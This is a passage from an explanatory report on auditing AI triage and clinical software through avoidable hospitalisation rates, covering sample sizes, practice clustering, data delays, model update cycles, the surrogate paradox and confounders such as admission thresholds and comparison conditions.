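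### How many people an audit needs

Suppose that one group of people has the AI system and an equally large group does not. The number of person-years needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) ÷ (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

where *r*₁ is the admission rate without the system and *r*₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The squared sum is 7.84.

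Take the Dutch rate of 89.8 per 10,000 and a 10% rise, so that *r*₁ is 0.00898 and *r*₂ is 0.009878. Then

*n* = 7.84 × 0.018858 ÷ 0.000898² ≈ 183,000 person-years per group.

If the auditor counts only people with at least one admission, the lower base rate raises this to about 226,000.

A 10% rise in the total would be a very large effect for most AI systems, because they influence only some admissions. Suppose that 46% of admissions are preventable, a little above the 41% that primary care physicians gave for their own patients in a study cited by Paul and colleagues. Suppose also that the system influences a fifth of the preventable ones, and that its faults increase that fifth by half. The total then rises by

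0.46 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.046, or 4.6%.

This is a seriously defective system, since it causes half as many admissions again among the cases it influences. Yet *r*₂ is only 0.009393, and

*n* = 7.84 × 0.018373 ÷ 0.000413² ≈ 844,000 person-years per group.

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the data needed, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates. An audit of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting the fault, but only after the system had caused about 350 extra admissions in the exposed group.

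A 4.6% change is also no bigger than ordinary drift. *Patterns of emergency admissions for ambulatory care sensitive conditions* (Santos, Rice and Gravelle, 2020) reports that the ratio of observed to expected admissions for English practices rose by 4.7% between 2004 and 2017. More data makes an estimate more precise, but it can't show whether the software caused such a rise.

### Why the number of practices matters too

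These figures assume that each person's risk is independent of everyone else's, but patients at one practice share the same doctors, receptionists and nearby hospital, and usually all get the AI system on the same day. A thousand more patients from a practice already in the audit therefore add less information than a thousand from a new one.

*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a formula that allows for this:

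practices per group = 1 + 7.84 × [(*r*₁ + *r*₂) ÷ *y* + *k*²(*r*₁² + *r*₂²)] ÷ (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

Here *y* is the number of person-years per practice, and *k* is the standard deviation of the practices' true rates divided by their average. If *k* is zero, the formula gives almost the same answer as before.

The Dutch study allows a rough estimate of *k*. After adjusting for patients' characteristics and leaving out the extremes, Paul and colleagues found that the share of patients with an avoidable hospitalisation ranged from 0.58% to 0.84% between practices. If that range covers the middle 95% of practices, *k* is about 0.09. The average practice in the study had about 2,850 patients. One year's data would then need:

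| Rise in total admissions | Person-years per group, ignoring practices | Practices per group | Person-years per group, allowing for practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 183,000 | 80 | 228,000 |
| 4.6% | 844,000 | 360 | 1.03 million |

Following the same practices for longer increases *y* but doesn't change the term with *k*, so detecting a 4.6% rise requires at least 64 practices per group, however long the audit lasts. Comparing each practice with its own past would remove some of the variation between practices.

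Practices also differ in size. In a British trial described in *Cluster randomized trials utilizing primary care electronic health records*, the number of eligible adults per practice ranged from 811 to 16,984. With that much variation, the larger audit in the table would need about 5% more practices.

A *k* of 0.09 may be optimistic, because the Dutch researchers could adjust for dozens of illnesses. *Evaluation of SINERGIAPS, an intervention to improve patient safety* (Fiol-deRoque, Vidal Mansilla and colleagues, 2024) describes a Spanish trial with avoidable hospitalisations as its main outcome. Its sample-size calculation used an average of 11.2 per 1,000 patients and a standard deviation between health centres of 3.3, or 29% of the average, although part of that variation is chance. The trial needed 118 centres to detect a 15% fall. By the same calculation, it would have needed more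 than 1,200 to detect a 4.6% change.

If whole regions adopt an AI system at once, even the number of practices overstates how much independent data the audit has. Santos and colleagues found that 41.8% of the variation between English practices in 2017 lay between the 207 local bodies that then commissioned care. If three of those bodies buy a triage tool for 100 practices in total, the auditor has closer to three independent observations than to 100.

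### Hospital data and the life of a model

American hospital data can take years to reach the public. HCUPnet added state inpatient data for 2023 in February 2026 and data for 2024 in June 2026. A patient admitted in January 2023 appeared in the figures three years later. AHRQ's *Availability of HCUP Databases* lists the more detailed files that researchers can buy. On 19 November 2026, ten of the 36 participating states had files for 2025. Most other states' files ended in 2024, but California's ended in 2022 and Nevada's in 2020.

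Some states release data much faster. *Status of Data Requests*, from the Massachusetts health data agency CHIA, shows that inpatient records for the year to September 2025 were available in May 2026. MHDO, Maine's equivalent, released records for the last quarter of 2024 in early July 2025. A health system can look at its own admissions even sooner, but it will miss patients who went to hospitals outside the system.

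AI developers often replace a model within months. Suppose a triage tool goes live in January 2027 and its developer updates the model every six months. If data for 2027 come out as quickly as HCUPnet's did for 2024, the auditor will have them in June 2029, when the fifth version is in use. With Maine's timing, the auditor would have them in July 2028, when the fourth version arrives. In both cases, the 2027 admissions would mix the effects of the first two versions.

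Auditing each version separately requires more people. A version in use for six months needs twice as many people as one in use for a year to produce the same number of person-years, so the 844,000 per group becomes 1.7 million, before any allowance for practices. A version in use for three months needs 3.4 million. AHRQ stopped offering quarterly rates in 2019, partly because many conditions are seasonal and partly because the counts were too small to be reliable. A three-month audit would have both problems, and would at least need a comparison group from the same three months.

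It is also hard to separate the effects of successive versions. If harm can take 30 days to appear, an admission in the first month after an update may be due to the old version or the new one. For a tool that selects patients for a year of nurse visits, the effects of several versions would overlap almost completely.

The auditor could instead pool all versions and assess the service as a whole. This tests whether patients are better off where the service operates, but it can hide a bad release. If one of four quarterly versions raises admissions by 4.6% and the others have no effect, admissions rise by about 1.15% over the year. Detecting a rise that small would take about 13 million person-years per group.

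The expected rate can also be out of date. AHRQ based its 2025 software on hospital data from 2020 to 2022, which include the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic. Data from before a system's launch are useful because the system cannot have affected them, but an auditor should not assume that admissions in 2026 would have looked like those in 2022 without the system. A group without the system, observed over the same months, is a better reference.

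### Which deployments are large and stable enough

The table below shows the smallest rise that an audit would have an 80% chance of detecting with a given amount of data, at the Dutch base rate and without any allowance for practices. The last column assumes, as before, that the AI system influences 9.2% of all admissions (a fifth of 46%).

| Person-years per group | Smallest detectable rise in all admissions | Rise needed in the admissions the system influences |
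|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 46% | 500% |
| 50,000 | 20% | 210% |
| 200,000 | 9.6% | 100% |
| 1 million | 4.2% | 46% |
| 5 million | 1.9% | 20% |

A single practice cannot realistically audit its own software this way. American research on doctors' performance reached a similar conclusion in 2009. Nyweide and colleagues calculated that a practice would need 19,069 Medicare patients to reliably detect a 10% difference in preventable hospitalisations, MDedge reported. That is far fewer than 183,000, largely because older people are hospitalised much more often. Even so, according to the Commonwealth Fund, no practice had enough patients, and combining two or three years of data did not solve this.

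An audit needs more precise rates than a comparison of counties does. AHRQ states that most of its indicators are stable for all but the smallest areas, those with fewer than about 2,000 to 3,000 adults, and that is stable enough to compare counties. But at the reference rate of 900 per 100,000, an area with 3,000 adults would average 27 admissions a year, and chance alone could take the number as low as 17 or as high as 37.

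For software used with the general population, an audit is therefore realistic only for national or large regional services, with around a million people in each group and hundreds of practices. These services also need to keep essentially the same model, instructions and urgency thresholds for about a year. A health system that wants an audit could require this in its contract, or require the developer to keep the old version running in some practices while others switch to the new one. If a tool reaches the whole country at once, there may be nobody left to compare its users with.

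Audits of systems for very ill patients need far fewer people. If software monitors people with heart failure who have 20 admissions per 100 person-years, and its faults raise this rate by 10%, the same formula gives about 8,200 person-years per group, although repeat admissions would increase the number. Detecting a larger effect takes even fewer people. *Assessment of an Interactive Digital Health–Based Self-management Program to Reduce Hospitalizations* describes a trial that measured hospital admissions for any cause among people with several chronic diseases. The researchers expected 70% of patients to go into hospital over two years, and calculated that 270 patients would give a 78% chance of detecting a 25% reduction. They planned to recruit 300 to allow for dropouts, but stopped at 230 because they had approached every eligible doctor in the province.

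## How well the rate reflects the quality of care

Given enough people, an auditor can measure an avoidable-hospitalisation rate very precisely, but the rate may still be a poor guide to the care those people received. Researchers have tested this by asking whether anyone could have prevented individual admissions, and by checking whether admissions fall when care improves. These tests can give different results. Clinicians may agree that half of a town's heart failure admissions were preventable, but if these patients mainly lacked somebody at home to help with their tablets, better GPs won't lower the rate much. Better care could also lower the rate when only a tenth of admissions are preventable, as long as it prevents that tenth.

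### Whether the admissions were preventable

The expert panels in the Australian DaPPHne study (Diagnosing Potentially Preventable Hospitalisations) judged actual patients, whereas most such panels have judged diagnosis codes. In *What could prevent chronic condition admissions assessed as preventable*, Longman, Johnston and colleagues (2021) describe how nurses recruited patients aged 45 and over at two rural hospitals and one metropolitan hospital in New South Wales. All had been admitted with heart failure, COPD, angina or complications of diabetes. Each case report combined the hospital notes with interviews with the patient and their GP.

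Each hospital had a panel of three local clinicians: a GP, a chronic disease nurse and a specialist physician. For each admission, the panel members first decided alone whether they were reasonably confident that it was preventable, reasonably confident that it was not, or unable to say. If they disagreed, they discussed the case until they reached a consensus. They considered only the three months before the admission and assumed that patients could have changed any of their health behaviours. That assumption probably raised the number of admissions they judged preventable.

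The panels judged 148 of 323 admissions (46%) preventable. The share was 39% in the rural district and 58% in the metropolitan one. By condition, it was 27% for angina (based on only 33 cases), 35% for diabetes, 47% for COPD and 63% for heart failure. The other 175 admissions include some that the panels could not classify.

These 323 admissions are a small and unrepresentative part of those the nurses screened. Of 7,822 admissions, 1,808 were potentially eligible, and patients consented for 791. The researchers dropped 240 because the final diagnosis did not fit and 222 because they lacked an interview with the GP, which the researchers considered essential. Six patients withdrew. The patients whose cases reached a panel understood health information better, were less distressed and were less likely to have seven or more diagnoses. The study also left out people in residential care and anyone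 unable to give consent. The direction of the bias is hard to know, because sicker patients may have had fewer preventable admissions, but patients whose GP never gave an interview may have had worse care.

The gap between the districts matters more for an audit than the overall figure. If two districts each had 1,000 listed admissions, the DaPPHne shares would make 390 preventable in one and 580 in the other, although their rates would look the same. Longman and colleagues conclude that comparing districts' rates may not be productive. However, some of the gap may come from the panels, since different clinicians judged the rural and metropolitan cases.

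The panels and the patients' GPs also recorded what might have prevented each admission. In 144 of the 148 cases, community services such as home support, cardiac nursing or help with coordinating care were missing, inadequate or not used. Patients' difficulties in managing their illness or following their treatment contributed to 123 cases, and inadequate GP care to 121. The criticisms of GP care mostly concerned medication, follow-up and the lack of a plan for worsening symptoms, all of which software might affect. But service, clinician and patient problems occurred together in 72% of the preventable rural admissions and 86% of the metropolitan ones. One rural patient with heart failure had turned down a cardiac nurse, saw the GP less often than asked, and ignored advice to limit salt. If an AI system had also failed this patient, that failure would have been only one of several causes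 of the admission.

In *Does practice analysis agree with the ambulatory care sensitive conditions' list* (Fleetcroft, Hardcastle and colleagues, 2018), teams from 20 GP practices in the East of England judged 17 of 130 unplanned medical admissions (13%) preventable by factors under primary care's control. Under the official NHS list, 36 (28%) counted as preventable. Hospital clerks picked the admissions at random, whatever the diagnosis, and each team reviewed its own patients' notes in a structured case audit.

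The two methods often picked different patients. Of the 36 listed admissions, the practices judged 25 not preventable and 10 preventable, and gave no verdict on one. The practices agreed with the list in 75% of cases, but chance would have produced 67% agreement. This gives a kappa of 0.253, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The list is still somewhat informative, because practices judged 29% of listed admissions preventable but only 7% of the others. But it missed 7 of the 17 admissions they judged preventable. These included admissions for constipation, anxiety and lung cancer, and two for illnesses that were close to listed conditions but had different codes: type 1 diabetes without complications, and bronchopneumonia. Five of the seven came through out-of-hours services, so someone who relied on the list to audit an out-of-hours triage tool could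 miss many of the relevant cases.

The practices were judging their own work, which gave them a reason to be lenient. They also answered a narrower question than the Australian panels, who counted failures anywhere in the health service. Only 26% of the selected patients gave consent, and practices thought some patients were too unwell to take part.

Even clinicians with no stake in the result disagree about which admissions were avoidable. Walker, Ghali and colleagues (2017), in *ACSC Indicator*, asked three hospital physicians in Calgary to read the same 82 charts of patients admitted with uncomplicated high blood pressure. One rated 27 admissions avoidable, another 22 and the third only 5. All three agreed on just three. Walker and colleagues suggest either abandoning the indicator or developing explicit criteria for avoidability. Hospital charts contain little about earlier outpatient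 care, though, which made avoidability particularly hard to judge in this test.

If unpreventable admissions are equally common with and without the AI system, they only add noise, which the earlier sample-size calculation allowed for. But the auditor would see a difference between the groups that has nothing to do with care if these admissions were more common in one of them.

### Whether better access and continuity lower the rate

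Patients who go into hospital have more GP appointments beforehand than similar patients who stay out, which is not what one would expect if they were admitted because they couldn't see a GP. Vuik, Fontana and colleagues (2017), in *Do hospitalisations for ambulatory care sensitive conditions reflect low access*, used the linked records of 300,000 English patients for 2008 to 2012. They matched 3,957 people who had an emergency admission for a chronic ACSC with patients at the same practice who were of the same sex and a similar age and had the same number of these conditions. In the six months before admission, the admitted patients averaged 7.12 contacts with their practice, against 5.57 for their matches over the same months.

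The Dutch insurance study found much the same. Paul and colleagues compared 6,344 people over 65 who went into hospital for COPD with 63,440 similar patients who did not. In the month before the admission, 97% of the hospitalised patients had contact with a GP or specialist, compared with 73% of the others. Across the whole insured population, the amount of outpatient care a practice's patients received had almost no association with admissions.

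Paul and colleagues take this as a sign that professionals knew how ill their patients were but could not keep them out of hospital. They advise against using the indicator to judge Dutch primary care until someone can explain why rates vary. Vuik and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the rate should not be used specifically to measure access, though it may reflect other aspects of quality. Their reading seems better, because people see doctors more when they are ill, and neither study could tell whether the appointments did any good. A patient who phones the practice and is wrongly told that the problem can wait still counts as having had a contact. For an AI audit, the finding is mildly encouraging, because most of these patients gave a person or a piece of software a chance to respond.

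In Rio de Janeiro, the association was the opposite. *Expansion of primary healthcare and emergency hospital admissions among the urban poor* followed 1.2 million adults from 2012 to 2016, while the city extended a family health programme to poor neighbourhoods. Each extra consultation was associated with a 3% lower rate of ACSC admissions. Perhaps consultations in Rio reflected who had gained access to a doctor, whereas in England, where nearly everyone has a GP, they reflected who was ill. But the study also links each consultation to 63% fewer readmissions within 30 days for any cause except childbirth, which seems far too large an effect for one appointment. People well enough to visit a clinic may have been less likely to return to hospital anyway.

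A 2025 study from Estonia, *Effect of primary health care on hospitalizations*, reports that the odds of hospitalisation for patients with ambulatory care sensitive conditions (ACSCs) fell over 15 years as their outpatient contacts increased, and attributes this to better management. However, more than 45% of Estonians had at least one of these conditions on record by 2020. If doctors were diagnosing milder cases over time, the average patient's odds would have fallen even without better care.

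The evidence is more consistent for continuity, meaning that patients usually see the same doctor. Barker, Steventon and Deeny (2017), in *Association between continuity of care in general practice and hospital admissions*, studied 230,472 English patients aged 62 to 82. They measured continuity as the share of a patient's GP contacts with the doctor that patient saw most, which averaged 0.61. After adjustment for age, illnesses, deprivation and number of contacts, patients whose score was 0.2 higher had 6.2% fewer ACSC admissions (95% interval 4.9% to 7.6%).

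*Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations*, a 2025 systematic review, covers 11 studies of hospital admissions with 13.6 million participants. Ten of the studies found clearly fewer admissions among patients with better continuity. The review concludes, with moderate certainty, that continuity probably lowers the risk of admission by 10% to 15%.

The case for the indicator would be stronger if continuity of care reduced ACSC admissions more than other admissions. *Association between continuity of care (COC), healthcare use and costs* summarises a Canadian study of 1,863 older people in which high continuity was associated with 33% lower odds of an ACSC admission and 17% lower odds of any admission. Only the first result was statistically significant. This is a hint of a larger effect on ACSC admissions, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap heavily,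 so the study doesn't show that the two effects differ.

Continuity is also hard to measure. Hetlevik, Holmås and Monstad (2021), in *Continuity of care, measurement and association with hospital admission and mortality*, argue that the usual index may exaggerate the association between continuity and admissions and deaths. Barker and colleagues measured continuity and admissions over the same two years, so an admission could have changed which doctor a patient saw afterwards. They also cannot tell whether continuity prevents admissions or is just more common in practices that are good in other ways. In the United States, Allam and Chan (2025), in *Healthcare Continuity in Crisis*, used follow-up visits after hospital discharge as a proxy for continuity. They expected states with more of these visits to have fewer avoidable hospitalisations, but their results contradicted this.

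### Whether improving clinical care lowers the rate

Better evidence comes from following practices over time. Van der Pol, Olajide and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of quality and accessibility of primary care on emergency admissions*, analysed 907 Scottish practices over seven years. For each of seven chronic conditions, they tested whether practices that scored better on measures of care had fewer emergency admissions, allowing for each practice's earlier admission rate.

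Most measures of clinical care showed no significant association with admissions. Of the five that did, four were linked to fewer admissions and one, the use of beta-blockers in heart patients, was linked to more admissions for angina. No clinical measure had a detectable association with admissions for asthma, COPD or high blood pressure. Access to care had the largest associations. A 10% improvement in patients' ability to see or speak to a doctor or nurse within two working days was associated with 5.6% fewer admissions for asthma and 9.6% fewer for high blood pressure.

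Some of these results look like chance. Flu vaccination was associated with fewer admissions for stroke but not for COPD, although flu attacks the lungs. Van der Pol and colleagues say the many null results could mean that either the admissions or the clinical measures are poor markers of care. Practices scored highly on most measures, which left little variation to study, and a practice can be good at meeting targets without giving especially good care. The study therefore can't settle which explanation is right, but it suggests that an auditor should expect small effects that vary by condition.

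The clinical measures came from the Quality and Outcomes Framework, a British scheme introduced in April 2004 that links part of GPs' income to their performance. Harrison, Dusheiko and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of a national primary care pay for performance scheme*, used it as a natural experiment. Almost every practice joined at once, so they compared conditions rather than practices inside and outside the scheme. They followed admissions at 6,975 English practices from 1998 to 2011, both for ACSCs whose care the scheme rewarded, such as asthma, diabetes and heart disease, and for ACSCs whose care it did not, such as cellulitis and dehydration. The two groups had different trends before 2004, so the researchers projected each trend forward and measured how far admissions departed from it.

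In the scheme's first year, admissions for the rewarded conditions were 2.7% lower relative to the unrewarded ones. By 2010–11 the difference was 8.0% (95% interval 6.9% to 9.1%), or about 53,000 fewer emergency admissions a year. The fall was 10.9% compared with conditions not on the ACSC list. This is probably the best evidence that the rate can respond to a change in primary care, and the timing supports it, because there was no difference in the year before the scheme began.

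Martin Roland, who co-wrote the study, told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that it was among the first to show that pay for performance affected long-term health outcomes. Roland had advised the government and doctors' negotiating teams while they were developing the scheme. In the paper, Harrison and colleagues are more cautious and do not attribute the whole fall to the scheme, because recorded care had improved only modestly, and more in measuring things like blood pressure than in treatment. Other reforms, including a four-hour limit on waits in emergency departments, arrived at around the same time and could have distorted the comparison if they affected, say, dehydration more than chest pain.

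Grigoroglou, Munford and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a national primary care pay-for-performance scheme*, compared small areas of England in 2015–16. Each additional percentage point in practice score was associated with 0.7% fewer admissions for the conditions covered by the scheme. Within most regions, areas near the top scored four to seven points higher than areas near the bottom, a gap that corresponds to only about 3% to 5% of admissions.

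The pay scheme cost around £1 billion a year, covered nearly every practice in the country and may have lowered the relevant admissions by 8%. So if a vendor reports that a triage tool has cut those admissions by 20%, an auditor should first suspect that the comparison is faulty or that the tool has changed something other than the quality of care.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose that a new booking tool steers patients towards their usual GP and raises the average continuity score from 0.6 to 0.8. The vendor could cite Barker and colleagues and credit the tool with preventing 6% of admissions. But patients who score 0.8 today mostly do so because they have a stable practice and a doctor they like. The tool might produce the same score by making patients wait a week until their usual doctor is free, and that wait could put some of them in hospital. Barker and colleagues warn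 that raising continuity will not necessarily reduce admissions. Continuity may also be hard to raise. They report that when England made practices assign patients a named GP, this had no discernible effect on continuity in the first nine months, at least among patients aged 75.

Comparisons between areas are even riskier, because areas also differ in poverty and in how readily hospitals admit people. Mercier, Georgescu and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of primary care on potentially avoidable hospitalizations in France*, studied 612 postcode areas in the Occitanie region. A single statistical model did not fit all the areas, so the researchers split the region into a poorer zone and a better-off one. In the better-off zone, areas where more people had seen a GP at least once that year had fewer avoidable hospitalisations, but areas with easier access to GPs had more. Neither association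 was statistically significant in the poorer zone. An auditor who applied an estimate of the effect of access from one zone to the other could easily be wrong, and the estimate would be a much less reliable guide to the effect of software.

An AI system can reduce admissions in ways that harm patients, so a lower rate would not necessarily mean better care, even if better care always lowered the rate.

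### How a tool can reduce admissions and harm patients

Statisticians who run clinical trials call a proxy outcome a surrogate when they use it to judge a treatment. In 1989 the American statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when this is legitimate: a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome that matters. The treatment must affect both, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. The most demanding condition is that, once one knows the surrogate, knowing whether the patient had the treatment adds nothing to the prediction. For an AI tool judged by admissions, this means

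P(harm | admission status, tool) = P(harm | admission status).

People admitted to hospital must be as likely to come to harm with the tool as without it, and so must people who are not admitted. The tool can then affect harm only by changing admissions.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people with chronic illnesses, anyone who dies or suffers lasting damage within three months counts as harmed. Without the tool, 1,000 go into hospital and 100 of them are harmed, along with 90 of the 9,000 who stay at home. The tool gets 100 people treated early enough to avoid hospital, so that only one of them is harmed instead of 10. It also reassures another 100 who do need a hospital bed, so they stay at home and 40 of them are harmed instead of 10.

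| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| People admitted | 1,000 | 800 |
| Harmed among those admitted | 100 (10%) | 80 (10%) |
| People not admitted | 9,000 | 9,200 |
| Harmed among those not admitted | 90 (1.0%) | 131 (1.4%) |
| **Total harmed** | **190** | **211** |

Admissions fall by 20% while harm rises by 11%. This is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a tool lowers a surrogate (here, admissions) that is positively correlated with harm, yet increases harm. A correlation study would miss the problem, because people admitted to hospital are at far greater risk than the rest, with or without the tool. Testing Prentice's criterion would reveal it, because the risk among those who stay at home rises from 1.0% to 1.4% with the tool.

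Improving a measure that predicts an outcome may not improve the outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that two of the drugs suppressed these irregular heartbeats but increased deaths compared with a placebo.

The criterion can also fail when a tool is harmless. Suppose the tool's only effect is to keep 100 mildly ill people out of hospital, none of whom would have been harmed either way. Admissions fall from 1,000 to 900, but 100 of those admitted are still harmed, so the risk for a patient in hospital rises from 10% to 11%. Nobody is worse off, but the remaining patients are sicker on average. An auditor who finds that the criterion fails therefore still has to find out why.

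### The evidence an AI audit needs

An auditor who relied on admissions alone would need evidence for each step of the argument. Clinicians would have to agree that the kind of failure the AI system might cause leads to admissions for the chosen conditions. DaPPHne provides some evidence of this for four chronic illnesses, but its panels considered GPs, services and patients, not software. The auditor would also need evidence that changing the relevant part of care changes the rate. The closest evidence comes from the British pay scheme, but that scheme changed many things at once.

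The biggest gap is the lack of evidence that patients do better when an intervention lowers the rate. The best test would be to collect many trials of similar AI systems that measured both admissions and harm, and see whether the systems that reduced one also reduced the other. That is not yet possible, since Lunde's search found outcome evaluations for hardly any of the AI devices on the American market. The pay scheme's record is not reassuring either. Grigoroglou and colleagues cite research from its early years that found no overall effect on mortality, even though admissions for the rewarded conditions had fallen.

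An auditor can at least count deaths alongside admissions, and should be careful not to exclude them by accident. Barker and colleagues left out patients who died during the study so that everyone had two full years of data, and the Canadian list also excludes deaths in hospital. Such rules may be reasonable when comparing regions, but in an audit they could remove the people the software harmed.

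However, an audit that counts deaths and other serious harm needs many more people. In the example above, the sample-size formula from the previous section gives about 3,500 people per group to detect the fall in admissions and about 71,000 to detect the rise in harm. An audit with 10,000 people in each group would almost certainly detect the fall in admissions but would probably miss the rise in harm.

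## Separating the AI system's effect from other causes

Suppose an audit finds that avoidable hospitalisations rose after a triage tool went live. The tool may have caused the rise, but a bad winter, an ageing population or a hospital that now admits people it used to send home could also explain it. The auditor cannot observe how many admissions there would have been without the tool, and so has to estimate that number from admissions for other conditions, at other practices or in earlier years.

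### Illness, poverty, distance and season

Differences between populations are far larger than the effects most audits are meant to detect. The seriously defective AI system in the earlier sample-size example raised admissions by 4.6%. By contrast, *The Contribution of Geography to Disparities in Preventable Hospitalisations* (Harrold, Randall and colleagues, 2014) reports age-standardised rates for New South Wales of 76.5 preventable admissions per 1,000 Indigenous people and 27.3 per 1,000 other residents. Remoteness explains only part of this gap, because Indigenous people still had 2.16 times as many admissions as others of the same age and sex in the same local area. Rates for otherwise similar people also typically differed by 50% between two areas picked at random.

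Hospital records don't show why such gaps exist. Harrold and colleagues could not tell how much of the gap came from more disease, more severe disease, worse access to care or different admission practices.

Distance to care can raise or lower the figures, depending on the type of facility. *Geographic Variations and Facility Determinants of Acute Care Utilization and Spending* (2024) covers 48.3 million Americans on Medicaid. Counties averaged 26.3 emergency department visits and admissions for ambulatory care-sensitive conditions per 1,000 person-months. With poverty and chronic illness held equal, every 100 miles to the nearest urgent care clinic was associated with 4.3 more of these events, while every 100 miles to the nearest emergency department was associated with 8.8 fewer. One more chronic illness per person was associated with 11.9 more events. Nearly all the events were emergency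 visits, so the figures may not hold for admissions alone.

Season matters most when an audit is short. If a tool goes live in October and the auditor compares the next six months with the previous six, winter infections will make almost any tool look harmful. Comparing the same months in different years helps, but not enough when one winter is much worse than another.

### Hospitals that admit more readily

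The admission threshold is how ill a patient must be before a hospital or doctor admits them. Hospitals have a lot of discretion over it. According to *Variation in emergency department attendances and acute hospital admissions*, conditions that hospitals can often treat within a day made up 40.8% of emergency admissions at 21 English hospitals in the year to October 2022.

The best measurement of this discretion comes from Falster, Leyland and Jorm (2019), in *Do hospitals influence geographic variation in admission for preventable hospitalisation?*. They linked a health survey of 266,826 people aged 45 and over in New South Wales to public hospital records, and followed them for an average of 3.7 years. They counted 30,264 preventable admissions and, for comparison, 3,167 emergency admissions for heart attack and 1,550 for hip fracture.

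People in one area may use several hospitals, so the statistical model linked each person to all the hospitals that served their area, weighted by how often local patients used each one. It also adjusted for personal characteristics such as age, income, illnesses and self-rated health, and for remoteness and the local supply of GPs. After these adjustments, hospitals still differed from the state average by 26% on average for preventable admissions, compared with 10% for heart attack and 3% for hip fracture, which was not statistically significant.

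Almost any hospital will admit someone with a broken hip, so the number of these admissions depends on how many people break a hip. Doctors have more choice about whether to admit a patient with moderately bad asthma. If the model had failed to account for frailer patients around some hospitals, admissions for heart attacks and hip fractures should have varied widely as well. They varied little, which suggests that much of the 26% comes from doctors' decisions about whom to admit.

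The contrast alone doesn't prove this, because GPs also have less influence over hip fractures than over asthma, so poor primary care around some hospitals could produce the same pattern. But Falster and colleagues also found that areas relying more on small community and multipurpose hospitals, which are mainly rural, had higher rates of preventable admissions, and that the excess was confined to stays of two days or less. Poor primary care should have produced more long stays too, whereas cautious doctors keeping patients overnight because they live two hours away would produce mainly short ones.

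Some of these hospitals may also be doing the work of GPs in areas that have few. Only 18% of the people invited joined the survey, and the researchers stress that patients' own circumstances and health predicted admission better than the hospital did. Still, small hospitals received 55% of preventable admissions among people in remote areas. An auditor who compares rural practices that use an AI system with urban ones that do not may mostly be measuring differences between their local hospitals.

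Thresholds also change over time. Harrison and colleagues note that England's four-hour limit on emergency department waits led hospitals to admit thousands of patients whom they would otherwise have treated and discharged. An AI system launched in the same month would have looked dangerous. (The system may also change admission decisions itself, which is a separate problem.)

### Do avoidable admissions have causes of their own?

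If poverty and hospital policy drive every kind of admission, an avoidable-hospitalisation rate may add no information to the total number of admissions. Lynch, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2018) came close to this conclusion in *Drivers of potentially avoidable emergency admissions in Ireland*. They studied 266,395 admissions for 14 conditions between 2014 and 2016, and tested which factors predicted them across Ireland's 26 counties. They then repeated the analysis for all other emergency admissions. The table shows how much the rate differed when a factor was one standard deviation higher, with the other factors held constant.

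| Factor | Potentially avoidable admissions | Other emergency admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 24% higher | 12% higher (not significant) |
| Share of emergency admissions lasting one day | 20% higher | 19% higher |
| Private health insurance | 8% lower | 7% lower |
| GPs per 100,000 people | 1% higher (not significant) | 2% higher (not significant) |

Lynch and colleagues treat one-day stays as a sign of hospital policy, though they accept that a surge in patients could also cause short stays. Because the columns for avoidable and other admissions look so similar, they suggest that the distinction may be less useful than people believed, and that the avoidable-hospitalisation rate may be a poor measure of a county's primary care.

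Hodgson and colleagues replied in the same journal that the analysis had picked up the causes that all emergency admissions share. They argued that the rate is informative only after those causes are removed. They pointed to an appendix in which Lynch and colleagues did something like this by analysing avoidable admissions as a proportion of all emergency admissions. Age, unemployment and whether people lived in town or country all predicted that proportion, so avoidable admissions had a pattern of their own.

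For an audit, Hodgson and colleagues have the better argument. Lynch and colleagues used the number of GPs rather than a direct measure of primary care quality, so they could not show that the rate fails to respond to quality. Their 14 conditions also came from British work on urgent care and included falls and non-specific chest pain, for which hospital policy probably matters more than for diabetes.

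But removing shared causes works only if they affect both kinds of admission equally, and the table suggests that unemployment does not. *Patient characteristics associated with hospitalisations for ambulatory care sensitive conditions in Victoria* (Ansari, Haider and colleagues, 2012) found a similar imbalance in Australia. For adults, the odds that an admission was for an ACSC rather than something else rose by 13% with every five years of age, and were 15% higher for rural residents. If a practice's patients get older, its avoidable admissions will therefore rise faster than its other admissions even if care stays the same. The auditor still needs to adjust for age and deprivation when calculating the expected rate.

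### Choosing comparison conditions

A comparison condition should be unaffected by the AI system but as sensitive to other causes as the listed conditions are. Few conditions meet both requirements. Hip fractures meet the first for software that advises on diabetes drugs, because the software won't cause them. But they fail the second. Hospitals admit nearly everyone with a broken hip, so a lower admission threshold would raise admissions for the listed conditions but not for hip fractures.

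It therefore makes sense to use two kinds of comparison condition. Hip fractures can reveal problems such as missing hospital records or an influx of frail patients. Conditions for which admission is optional, perhaps minor head injuries that doctors may or may not keep in overnight, can reveal a change in the threshold for admission. For a tool that deals with only one disease, other ACSCs can also serve as comparisons, since they depend on the same GPs and hospitals. A diabetes advice tool should not affect asthma admissions, for example. This won't work for a general triage tool, which could affect nearly every condition people contact a doctor about.

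If the system also affects admissions for the comparison conditions, the comparison will hide some of its effect. For example, a triage tool that sends too many people to hospital could raise admissions for head injuries along with everything else. An auditor using head injuries as the comparison would then subtract part of the harm the tool caused.

The auditor should also check that the two sets of admissions moved together before launch. In England they often have not. Santos and colleagues found that practices' ACSC admissions rose slightly overall between 2004 and 2017, while those for conditions in the national pay scheme for GPs fell by 20%. The scheme may have caused part of this difference, but Harrison and colleagues found that the trends differed before it began. Admissions were growing by 1.7% a year for the conditions it later rewarded and by 5.0% for the other ACSCs. From 1998–99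 to 2010–11, the rate fell by 10% for the rewarded conditions and rose by 39% for the others. An auditor who ignored the earlier trends could have reported a relative reduction of 35%, but the estimate that allows for them is 8.0%.

### A worked example

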